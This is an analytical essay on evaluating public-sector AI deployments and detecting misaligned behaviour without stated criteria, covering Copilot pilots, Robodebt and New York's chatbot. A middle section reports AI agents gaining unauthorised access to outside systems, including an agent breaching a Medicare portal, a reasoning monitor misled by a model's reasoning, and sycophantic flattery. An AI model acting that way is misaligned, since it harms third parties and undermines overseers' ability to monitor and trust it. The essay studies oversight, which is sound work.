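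The Government Digital Service's cross-government report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), relied mainly on a survey with 7,115 responses. Respondents chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes and got an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year. Eighty-two percent of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

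People who didn't use Copilot were probably less likely to answer the survey. Only 2% of respondents had not used it at all, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is large. If nobody responded twice, about 36% of the 20,000 licence holders answered. If all the others saved no time, the average saving falls from 26 minutes to about 9. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since many of them did use Copilot, but the survey alone can't show where the true average falls between 9 and 26 minutes. It could also be outside that range if respondents misjudged their own savings.

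The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) collected more detail. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and asked them to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used Copilot's output, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.

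The department then adjusted the reported savings. Suppose somebody spent an hour making a chart with Copilot and believed it would otherwise have taken three, a saving of two hours. If they threw the chart away, or made it only because Copilot was available, the department counted the hour as lost instead. The table gives the average hours saved per task.

| Task | As reported | Unused outputs counted as lost time | New tasks also counted as lost time |
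|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The adjustment barely affects drafting but turns the apparent gain from generating images into a loss. It is severe because it treats every new task as worthless, even though a civil servant who summarises a report she would otherwise have left unread may have learned something important. Still, asking people about new tasks detects the Cadillac tasks that METR describes, which asking only about time saved would miss.

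The department also watched 11 people do short exercises, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those without it. In the Excel exercise they were slower (25 minutes against 21) and less accurate.

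These groups had only two or three people each, so one weak Excel user could explain the difference in the data exercise. The Department for Business and Trade therefore treats the exercises as a supplement to the diaries. The exercises still illustrate how user satisfaction and time savings can both mislead. In the diaries, people were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74% of their data analysis tasks and reported saving time on them. A manager who timed only the slides would have recorded a time saving of more than seven minutes.

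Of the diary respondents, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. But the department found no robust evidence that the time they saved had made them more productive, and the few colleagues without licences whom it consulted had noticed no improvement. The department adds that productivity gains were "not a key aim" and that it collected little data on them. Productivity was one of the evaluation's three themes, but the questions on it were about time savings and extra work. With so little data, the lack of evidence does not prove that Copilot had no effect.

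Both evaluations had low response rates. The department's was 32%, and volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries, although volunteers and randomly chosen users were about equally satisfied. The department also had no baseline because it collected no data from participants before the pilot, and the diaries still asked people to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. The department warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments, so the difference between the reports can't be used to measure how far self-reports exaggerate. But its method could reveal a discarded image or a careless slide, unlike the cross-government survey's estimate of time saved.

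### What a pass mark would have changed

Neither report states a result at which departments would have given up their licences. The Government Digital Service defined value beforehand as improvements in efficiency, task completion rates and user satisfaction, but it did not specify how large any improvement had to be and published no measured completion rate. The Department for Business and Trade left value for money to a separate assessment.

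Both evaluators would have seen what else to measure if they had worked out a pass mark. Suppose, using invented figures, that a licence costs £250 a year, an hour of staff time is worth £25 and people work 225 days a year. The licence pays for itself if it frees ten hours of useful work a year, or less than three minutes a day. The 26-minute saving and the pessimistic figure of 9 minutes are both well above this.

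But the calculation assumes that people spend the saved time on useful work. For the licence to break even, about 10% of that time would have to become useful work if people save 26 minutes a day, and nearly 30% if they save 9. So the decision may depend less on the number of minutes saved, which both evaluations estimated, than on how people used the time. The Government Digital Service wrote that it could not identify how people had spent it. In the department's interviews, some people said they did more strategic work, while others said they attended training or took a walk at lunchtime.

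A walk may well be good for staff, and a department could reasonably count well-being as a benefit. But it would need to say so before deciding, because otherwise supporters of the rollout can cite well-being whenever the productivity figures are disappointing.

### Counting pilots and counting tools

The British government had the same difficulty on a larger scale with its AI Exemplars, a set of trial projects across departments. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) lists "difficulties evidencing value early on" among the common barriers to expanding a pilot, along with procurement and the state of departments' data. The government is moving to fewer, larger projects.

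The blog post presents the difficulty as an obstacle to growth, but it may also be useful information, since a pilot that can't be shown to have value may have none, or may have started without a baseline. The post doesn't separate these possibilities. Its examples of success also differ in kind. It reports that AI tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, which is a measure of use, and that AI has helped to shorten the wait for medical scan results, which patients would notice. Fewer, larger projects could each include a proper comparison, but they would also be harder to stop if the results were poor.

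The US government's 2025 inventory of how federal agencies use AI listed 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026), a commentary from Georgetown University's Beeck Center. Sidhu and Merluzzi argue that governments should measure success by faster, fairer and more reliable access to services rather than by the number of AI tools. Eligible Americans go without more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard, yet a significant share of government AI is used to look for fraud and other problems.

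When a benefits office uses a tool to flag suspicious claims, it can easily report how many claims were flagged, but nobody receives a report on people who were entitled to money and gave up claiming it. Sidhu and Merluzzi write that a system which catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed, even if its reported figures look good. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money that many welfare recipients did not owe, is a notorious example.

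The argument is weaker when applied to the inventory itself. A list of tools lets the public see where agencies use AI, and an agency on the list may also measure results in detail. The inventory shows how much AI the government has, and it would mislead only readers who took a longer list as a sign of better services. Finding fraud may also fit what legislators intended, since they may want both less fraud and easier access.

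The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials about buying AI from private companies. Some officials had trouble finding technical experts to judge the bids. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the agencies did not regularly collect and share lessons from their purchases. An agency that discovered a flaw like the one in Ontario's scoring would therefore have no routine way to warn the next buyer.

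### Ten systems at the Pentagon

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, covers individual systems at the Department of Defense and examines how well the department carries out its Responsible AI programme. The programme is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy and so speed up its adoption. By February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, including Maven, a system that finds objects in images and video for military commanders.

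GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each. Four said that no requirements for their system matched the tenets of Responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified operational risks.

The tenets are general principles of governance and trust, so a target-recognition system could have an exact accuracy requirement and still have none that matched a tenet. The first answer therefore doesn't show that four of the ten lacked a definition of success. The three who didn't know about monitoring are more relevant to detection, because a well-written criterion doesn't help if nobody watches the system's outputs. GAO itself cautions that the ten cases can't represent the whole department.

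Some of the obstacles were outside the teams' control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The council where the department's branches share advice on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and by February 2026 the division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

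In January 2026 the department ordered its staff to speed up the adoption of AI and to use metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission. The second instruction is close to what critics of undefined success want. GAO conducted its survey the previous summer, so the answers can't show whether anyone has followed it. Mission metrics also need careful wording. If analysts find more targets with Maven, for example, commanders still need to know how many were real.

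### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

In 2019 the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general reviewed PredPol, software that predicted where property crimes were likely so that officers could spend time there. The software's general aim was clearly to reduce crime, but the inspector general could not determine whether it had done so, partly because records of how long officers spent in the predicted areas were unreliable.

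To judge PredPol, the department would have needed to know where officers went and what would have happened to crime if they had patrolled as before. A precise target, such as 10% fewer car thefts, would not have provided this information. The inspector general had more success evaluating a second programme, which gave people points and listed those with the most as "chronic offenders". The review found from the files, without needing any measure of crime, that officers had selected people inconsistently.

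In 2019 the department ended the programme that included the list, and in 2020 it stopped using PredPol. Critics had objected for years that such software sent officers back to neighbourhoods they already policed heavily, but the police chief cited the financial strain of the pandemic, not the unanswered question about crime. Spending caps similarly ended tokenmaxxing at some companies.

### Faster licences in Wisconsin

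Sidhu and Merluzzi cite Wisconsin as an example of a government that tracked the right outcome. Nurses, contractors and cosmetologists there need a licence before they can start work, so each week of delay costs them wages. Sidhu and Merluzzi write that the state's licensing department used AI to cut the wait. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and workers earned an estimated $54 million more because they started sooner.

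The outcome is well chosen because it measures what applicants get, not how often staff use a tool. The evidence that AI caused the rise is much weaker, since the department compared one period with earlier ones. Extra staff, simpler rules, a new online form or any other change could also account for it. New Jersey's fall in pretrial detention is hard to interpret for the same reason. Sidhu and Merluzzi also don't say whether the department had set a target before it brought in AI.

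More licences don't necessarily mean shorter waits either. When the queue is steady and every application ends in a licence,

average wait = applications pending ÷ licences issued per week.

Suppose 10,000 applications are pending and the department issues 1,000 licences a week, so people wait ten weeks. If more people apply, 13,500 applications may be pending while the department issues 1,350 licences a week. That is 35% more licences, but people still wait ten weeks. A fall in the wait, measured from application to decision, would be better evidence of improvement.

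The department could have measured AI's effect by introducing it first for randomly chosen types of licence and comparing their waiting times with the rest. The comparison might have been less accurate if staff moved between queues, but it would still have separated AI's effect from that of a reform that affected every licence.

Knowing whether the AI caused a change in waiting times matters more for deciding whether to buy more AI than for noticing that something has gone wrong. If waits had grown after the department introduced the AI, it would have had a reason to investigate before it knew the cause. But waiting times would not reveal every fault. Software that approved unqualified nurses would also shorten the queue, and the department would discover this only by checking a sample of the licences it had granted.

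## How misaligned behaviour is detected without stated criteria

A licensing department that finds an unqualified nurse while checking a sample of its files can tell that something has gone wrong without a written target. People detect much misbehaviour this way, by comparing what a system did with a law, a norm or a person's needs. The philosopher Michael Scriven went further in 1972, arguing that evaluators see more if nobody tells them what a programme is supposed to achieve.

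### Evaluation by someone who doesn't know the goals

Scriven thought goals narrow an evaluator's attention. Someone hired to check whether a reading scheme raised test scores will look at test scores, and may never ask whether the pupils have come to dislike books. He wanted to know what a programme does "without being cued as to what it is trying to do", and he thought evaluators could do without the goals. If a programme achieves its goal, that should show up among its effects, and if it doesn't show up, the stated goal is irrelevant.

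His proposal suits organisations like the benefits office. In *What, How, and Why?*, Youker (2019) asks what an evaluator should do when the people in charge disagree about the goals, have stated them badly or have never defined them. A goal-free evaluator can start work without settling the goals.

In a goal-free evaluation, an outside evaluator works with a *screener*, who removes every reference to goals from documents before the evaluator reads them. If a staff member starts to explain what the programme is for, the evaluator stops them. She decides where to look for effects partly by finding out what the people concerned need. She then makes observations and interviews people, considers which changes the programme could have caused, and compares those changes with the needs. In a *partial* goal-free evaluation, she learns the goals before the evaluation ends.

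In the benefits office, the screener would remove the phrase "to improve service" and the supplier's dashboard, which has a built-in definition of success. The evaluator would interview people who had used the chat, including some who never filed a claim. One might say she had asked about housing support and come away thinking it wasn't worth trying. An evaluator who had never heard of a closure rate would have no reason to count that conversation as a success.

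Youker compared 12 evaluations of this kind, whose subjects ranged from overnight care for people with dementia to a city's homelessness prevention programme. Ten relied on semi-structured interviews, typically with the people each programme served. Only six took precautions to hide the goals. In five, the evaluators said they chose the method to find unexpected or unknown outcomes. Eleven supplemented a goal-based evaluation, and none of the evaluators recommended the method as sufficient by itself.

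In eleven of the goal-free evaluations Youker studied, evaluators collected data only during or after the programme and had no control over who took part, so they could not firmly establish the programme's effects. *Who Needs Goals?*, by Youker, Zielinski and colleagues, describes the exception, in which evaluators tested summer camp counsellors before and after a day's training in skills such as feeding and bathing. Youker picked cases with enough documentation to analyse, and none of them involved AI. He recorded how evaluators worked and why, but did not count the faults they found that a goal-based evaluation had missed. The method is rare. A search of the literature from 1972 to 2012 found only about twenty evaluators with any claim to have used it. Scriven considered this a scandal, and according to slides by Youker (2017) he compared it to not using statistics.

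One objection is that an effect can't be judged good or bad without a standard. An evaluator who learns that 300 people gave up on their claims still has to decide whether that is a failure. Scriven's answer was to judge effects by the demonstrated needs of the people affected, in this case the need to pay their rent.

That answer works, but it still relies on a standard fixed in advance. An evaluator who establishes the needs before looking at the effects has set something like an outcome criterion without a threshold, though she wrote it rather than the office. Goal-free evaluation therefore counts against requiring deployers to state their own goals, but not against the idea that somebody has to decide what matters.

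Judging by needs doesn't test whether behaviour departed from intent. To find out, the evaluator would have to take her findings to the managers and ask whether they had wanted those results, as the auditor did in the case of the woman who never claimed. Goal-free evaluation is one way to find such cases.

How well interviews detect this problem depends on how common it is. If one user in 20 was entitled to support and gave up, an evaluator who interviewed 40 randomly chosen users would have an 87% chance of meeting at least one of them. If it was one in 200, the chance would be 18%. The evaluator could improve the odds by seeking out people with complicated finances, but would need a reason to suspect that they were more likely to have had this problem.

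### Intrusions that no criterion prohibited

Boundary violations can be judged against a standard that exists before deployment. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These were not deployments, but the systems were real. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

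The instructions didn't specify which systems the models could target. Anthropic still notified the affected organisations and judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It made this judgement without an outcome criterion, which contradicts the claim that detecting misalignment always requires one.

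Anthropic took longer to decide whether the models were at fault. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied solely on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Finding the incidents was harder than judging them. Anthropic's audits before release had given no indication of misalignment this severe. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents found in a search of about 141,000 test runs, but the search had missed some runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

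That result is reassuring, though a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four again. The search was feasible because a program can look for a public internet address, whereas a polite, truthful reply that discourages a claimant contains nothing so easy to search for. Automatic checks can miss intrusions too. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

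In the same summer, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent, which OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending, entered the portal on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and the agency's security staff first saw the email a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

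Judging the research task by its outcome could have made matters worse, since an agent might produce a better account of medical spending with non-public data. People condemned the breach because the agent's access was unauthorised. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor.

The law was a less definite standard than this reaction suggests. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government now plans an AI safety regulator and is considering new criminal offences. Australians could agree that the agent had misbehaved without agreeing on which law, if any, it had broken.

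OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Services Australia did not know about the breach until the email arrived. It depended on OpenAI, a foreign company, to search its own records and report what it found.

### The standards that developers publish

An organisation that buys access to a commercial model can also judge its behaviour against the developer's published standards. Anthropic publishes a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. Both documents call for honesty, rule out certain grave harms whatever a business wants, and let businesses adapt a model within limits, for example by confining it to one subject. A deployer that has written no criteria of its own can still cite the developer's standard if its assistant lies to a customer or flatters them.

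These standards are even somewhat relevant to the benefits office's problem. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should volunteer relevant information by default, so an auditor could fault the assistant for not mentioning that many people with irregular earnings are entitled to support.

But the constitution also lets a deployer's legitimate instructions outweigh that default, and the supplier may have asked for short replies and few handovers. A document written for every customer can't contain local facts, such as the share of entitled people who claimed when staff answered the phone, or how many lost claims would be too many to accept for a shorter queue. And it doesn't apply to a hospital's risk score or a program that calculates debts unless those systems use one of these models.

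### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In a discussion the following March, the city's commissioner for small business services said the chatbot had "garnered trust". He mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer had led to a lawsuit and said this "can't happen to government".

On 29 March 2024, the news sites The Markup and THE CITY published the results of their own tests of the chatbot, which required only a browser and knowledge of city law. The chatbot had told them that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, though landlords can refuse vouchers in rare circumstances.

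New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, promised to fix the chatbot's problems and kept it online, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city added a warning not to use the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said they could.

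A year later, the city extended the chatbot to cover government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When auditors asked about business waste, it replied that it had no information, then answered the same question in detail.

The auditors and the city's technology office also disagreed about how unhappy users were. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors put negative feedback at 71%, which matches the share of rated answers, and the office put it at about 2.25%, which matches the share of all answers. Using the lower figure to measure unhappiness assumes that everyone who left no rating was satisfied. The higher figure describes users in general only if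 those who rated answers were typical, and annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating.

The technology office claimed the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, while the auditors recalculated its accuracy from the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. Neither figure shows how often the chatbot was wrong, and the audit doesn't identify a minimum accuracy for keeping it in use. The city did have a written five-second limit on response time, so the auditors could point out that the chatbot's slower answers, which took 12 seconds or more, exceeded it. The technology office disputed this, replying that a more lenient limit applied.

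The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026 because of a budget gap. Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams that January, called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the site's reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving.

The reporters discovered the fault about six months after the launch, and the city took another 22 months to withdraw the product. Meanwhile, workers risked losing tips, tenants risked being turned away by landlords, and owners risked breaking the law on the city's advice. Neither the reporting nor the audit shows how many people acted on a wrong answer.

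### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but it raises the same question of how an automated system's errors are discovered. The scheme looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid because they had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, which the scheme estimated by averaging income over a longer period.

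Suppose somebody earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have concealed $13,000. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings but wrong for many people who move in and out of work. They are also the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

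The Robodebt scheme began in July 2015. Mortgage Business reports that it raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. These figures imply an average debt of roughly $3,500 to $4,300 per person.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the scheme continued even though a tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly rejected income averaging and several oversight agencies held inquiries. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.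 The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised. The royal commission reported in July 2023, eight years after Robodebt began. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution (The New Daily, 2023).

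| | New York chatbot | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Autumn 2023 | July 2015 |
| Public exposure | March 2024 | By the end of 2016 |
| End | By 4 February 2026 | November 2019 |
| From start to exposure | About 6 months | About 17 months |
| From exposure to end | About 22 months | About 35 months |

In both cases, most of the delay came after the public knew about the problem. The delay in Robodebt harmed recipients, who received demands for money that many did not owe. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Taxpayers later paid for the settlement.

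The government's totals could not be used to detect the error, because a false debt added to the recoverable sum just as a true one did. But officials had other evidence that the method was wrong, including tribunal decisions. Several of the commission's 57 recommendations concern getting such evidence to people who can act on it, by bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, publishing first-instance rulings, and giving frontline staff better ways to report problems.

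Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that an organisation without stated criteria can't detect misbehaviour. If the government intended to recover only genuine debts, people inside and outside it could see that the scheme was doing something else. If it cared mainly about savings, the scheme did what it intended until it had to repay the money. Either way, enforcing a written criterion would have required overcoming the same reluctance to act that made the tribunal ineffective.

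### Harm that brings few complaints

Complaints, appeals and news reports are effective when a person can tell that a system has wronged them. The expected number of complaints is

people harmed × share who notice × share of those who complain.

The invented figures below compare a leak of bank details with the benefits assistant's discouraging replies.

| | Leaked bank details | Discouraged claimants |
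|---|---|---|
| People harmed in a week | 5 | 100 |
| Share who notice | 90% | 2% |
| Share of those who complain | 50% | 10% |
| Expected complaints in a week | 2.25 | 0.2 |

The discouraging replies harm 20 times as many people but lead to less than a tenth as many complaints. The office would receive about ten of these complaints a year, mixed in with all its others, while 5,200 people went without support.

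Robodebt was close to ideal for detection through complaints, because people received a demand for a specific sum and had a tribunal to appeal to. If the same averaging error had led the government to underpay people by a few dollars a fortnight, they would have received no demand, and few would have known there was anything to appeal. The New York reporters could also test the chatbot easily, because anyone could question it and check its answers against the law, but outsiders can't question a hospital's risk score or an internal tool for sorting job applications.

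Harm spread thinly across many cases is sometimes discovered, as when researchers compared the health-cost algorithm's scores with patients' records. But this kind of divergence from a system's purpose may be visible only to someone who looks at the cases together, and a complaints department usually sees them separately.

Misaligned behaviour that is pleasant is even harder to detect, because the people receiving it may prefer it, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Testers and users did object to GPT-4o's flattery, but it was unusually blatant. When a user gets a sycophantic reply about a quarrel, the person with most reason to complain may be the partner or friend they quarrelled with, who never saw the reply.

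People who work with a system every day can catch some of what its users miss, as a caseworker in the benefits office might. But staff can only notice a change if they still do enough of the work themselves. If the office moved most enquiries to the assistant, fewer caseworkers would be able to notice a change, and they would gradually forget what used to be normal.

These cases can't show what share of misaligned behaviour goes undetected, since each is known only because somebody noticed it. The royal commission recommended that Australia consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could estimate the share by choosing 50 public deployments at random, having goal-free evaluators examine them, and comparing the faults they found with those already in the complaint files. If the evaluators found 40 serious faults and only 10 of those were in the files, people would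 have reported a quarter of the serious faults that the evaluators could see.

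## What prior criteria must contain to make divergence visible

Written criteria would have to catch faults that rarely lead to recorded complaints. Having criteria is not enough, since Supply Ontario had them and still approved AI scribes that named the wrong drug. One way to test a criterion is to imagine the system failing at its purpose and ask whether its result on that criterion would change. The benefits office's closure rate fails this test because a case counts as closed whether the person got an answer or gave up.

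Another test of a criterion is whether a system that does nothing useful could meet it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. An assistant that answered every question with a link to the rules might also have a high closure rate, because many people would leave without asking for a human.

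### Checking that the aims can be judged

An *evaluability assessment* checks, before an evaluation, whether a programme's aims are clear enough to judge it by. The American evaluator Joseph Wholey developed the method in the 1970s. Trevisan and Huang's *Evaluability Assessment* (2003) traces it to disappointing evaluations of the social programmes the US government started in the 1960s. Some of these programmes had goals that nobody could measure, or activities with no apparent connection to the intended result. Evaluators sometimes struggled to find out which official was responsible.

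A group of about seven to nine people, including programme staff and other stakeholders, reads the programme's documents and sketches how it is supposed to work. They interview the people involved, compare their accounts and judge whether the programme could plausibly produce its intended results. They may then recommend an evaluation, changes to the programme or no action. Wholey also wanted them to agree on objectives, side effects and indicators "on which the program can realistically be held accountable".

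Trevisan and Huang describe an assessment of the Georgia Research Alliance, a partnership between six universities and industry to develop the state's economy. The alliance had run for several years without a formal evaluation plan. Universities saw it as a way to do more research, and businesses as a way to develop products they could sell. Because significant results took 7 to 15 years to appear, the assessors planned periodic checks for managers and a fuller evaluation for policymakers. An organisation can plan its evaluation after launch, but by then it may have lost its baseline.

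Public Health Ontario's *Focus on evaluability assessment* lists four conditions that a programme must meet before anyone evaluates its outcomes. The people involved must share a clear understanding of the programme's aims and how it could achieve them, the users of the evaluation must agree on what they need to know, the data must be accessible, and somebody must be going to use the results. The benefits office fails the first two conditions. It meets the third as long as it keeps its chats, and nobody knows whether it meets the fourth because the managers have never discussed what would make them drop the assistant.

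By October 2018, researchers and officials had carried out at least fifteen evaluability assessments in Scotland, on subjects from free school meals to boxes of supplies for new babies. What Works Scotland's *Evaluability Assessment* (2018) reports that some led to full evaluations and others showed that a programme needed more work first. It recommends three workshops, on the programme's theory, the available data and the options for evaluation. Its lessons come from people who use the method, and it does not compare assessed programmes with unassessed ones.

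The method has also been useful for services delivered by chat. *Co-creating a program theory and evaluability assessment* applies it to an Irish mental health service for young people and notes that the UK's Medical Research Council recommends evaluability assessments. For the benefits office, the most useful finding before launch might have been that the office wasn't ready, because its managers had not chosen between shorter queues and complete claims.

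### Locating the step that fails

A *theory of change* sets out each step by which an activity should lead to its intended result, and the assumptions behind each step. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guide to evaluation, also recommends exploring the "negative programme theory", meaning all the reasons a step might not happen. In the benefits office, one reason would be that somebody reads a true statement about how often claims fail and decides not to claim.

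The invented figures below follow 1,000 people who are entitled to support and describe their circumstances to the office.

| Step | With staff | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Describe their circumstances | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Learn that they may be entitled | 900 | 700 |
| Start a claim | 720 | 610 |
| File a complete claim within a month | 600 | 550 |

The final row shows that 50 fewer people claim with the assistant, and the second row shows the stage at which they drop out. Of those who learn that they may be entitled, 79% file a claim with the assistant, compared with 67% with staff. The assistant may be better at helping with the form, but people who kept going after a discouraging reply may also have been more determined. Only an experiment could settle this.

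A theory of change helps only if somebody measures the steps that matter. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) describes an evaluation of an imaginary chatbot that helps people find information on a government website. The evaluators find that users are more satisfied than they were with an older chatbot and that fewer people phone the call centre. After considering other explanations, such as an overhaul of the website two months earlier, they conclude that the chatbot contributed to the improvement.

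The benefits assistant could pass this evaluation. People thanked it, and those who gave up had no reason to phone. In the guidance's example, another team tests the accuracy of the answers, but the assistant's discouraging replies would pass because they were true. The example's theory of change lists the number of issues resolved among the chatbot's outputs, but the evaluators collect no data on whether people got what they came for. The UK government describes the example as simplified, and elsewhere recommends a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume the project has failed and suggest why. A caseworker there might well have thought of people giving up.

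IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes four levels of evaluation that make this gap easier to see: whether the model is accurate, whether people can use the product, whether it changes what they do, and whether that change improves wider outcomes. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* warns that students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning. The office's closure rate belongs at the second level, and filing a claim at the third.

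### Turning worries into things to measure

*Context specification*, which Holmes and colleagues proposed in 2026, is a procedure for working out what an evaluation of an AI system should measure. Evaluators start with information about the people involved, the system's purpose, the workflow, the constraints on staff and any relevant rules. They then collect people's priorities, group them into constructs and propose indicators for each construct. They also describe *linking mechanisms*, plausible ways the system's behaviour could affect people's work and its results.

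Holmes and colleagues imagine a railway company with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers. Recruiters can also question a chatbot about candidates. One worry is that staff will rely on the tool too much and lose important skills. Holmes and colleagues name this construct "over-reliance" and suggest it could arise when recruiters under time pressure accept the highest-ranked candidates, and when the chatbot's summary shapes their opinion of an applicant. To investigate, the company needs to know how often staff override a ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary before the application. It would first have to find out whether anyone records overrides.

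The result is a *Context Brief*, which lists the people involved, the decisions they face, the constructs, the possible indicators and the remaining uncertainties. It also separates questions that evaluators can answer by testing the software from those that require watching people use it. The benefits office could give the assistant last year's phone enquiries to check in advance whether it tells people that they may be entitled, but it would have to follow real users to find out whether they go on to claim.

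Context specification is still a proposal. Holmes and colleagues report no test in a real deployment and call for trials under ordinary limits on time, staff and money. They also warn that the procedure depends on internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date. The brief doesn't supply final metrics, and their sample sets no limit for acceptable over-reliance. An organisation that finished the procedure would know what to measure but would still have to choose a threshold.

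### A set of criteria for the benefits office

The table shows what the office could write before launch, again with invented figures. The figures are based on an assumed 10,000 conversations a week, one in five of them with somebody who is entitled to support and describes their circumstances.

| Part | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Among entitled people who describe their circumstances in a chat, the share who file a complete claim within a month |
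| Baseline | 60%, from last year's phone enquiries matched to case files |
| Threshold | The share must be above 55%, allowing for sampling error |
| Harms that must not rise | Entitled people who leave without learning that they may have a claim; people promised money they won't get; waiting times for people who phone |
| Audit | Caseworkers read 500 conversations a week, which the office, not the supplier, draws at random |
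| Date of the verdict | The end of month seven, using conversations from months four to six |
| Rule for stopping | Staff take over complicated cases if 20 of any 100 entitled people in a week's audit leave without learning that they may have a claim |
| Decision-maker | The deputy head, who is not responsible for queues or the phone budget |
| Revisions | The office dates and publishes each change, says who had seen which results, and applies it only to later conversations |

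The threshold is below the baseline because no sample can prove that the share hasn't fallen at all, so the managers have to say how large a fall would be unacceptable. With 2,000 entitled people a week, a fall of five percentage points means 100 more people each week who don't claim. To rule out a fall of two points, caseworkers would have to read about six times as many conversations.

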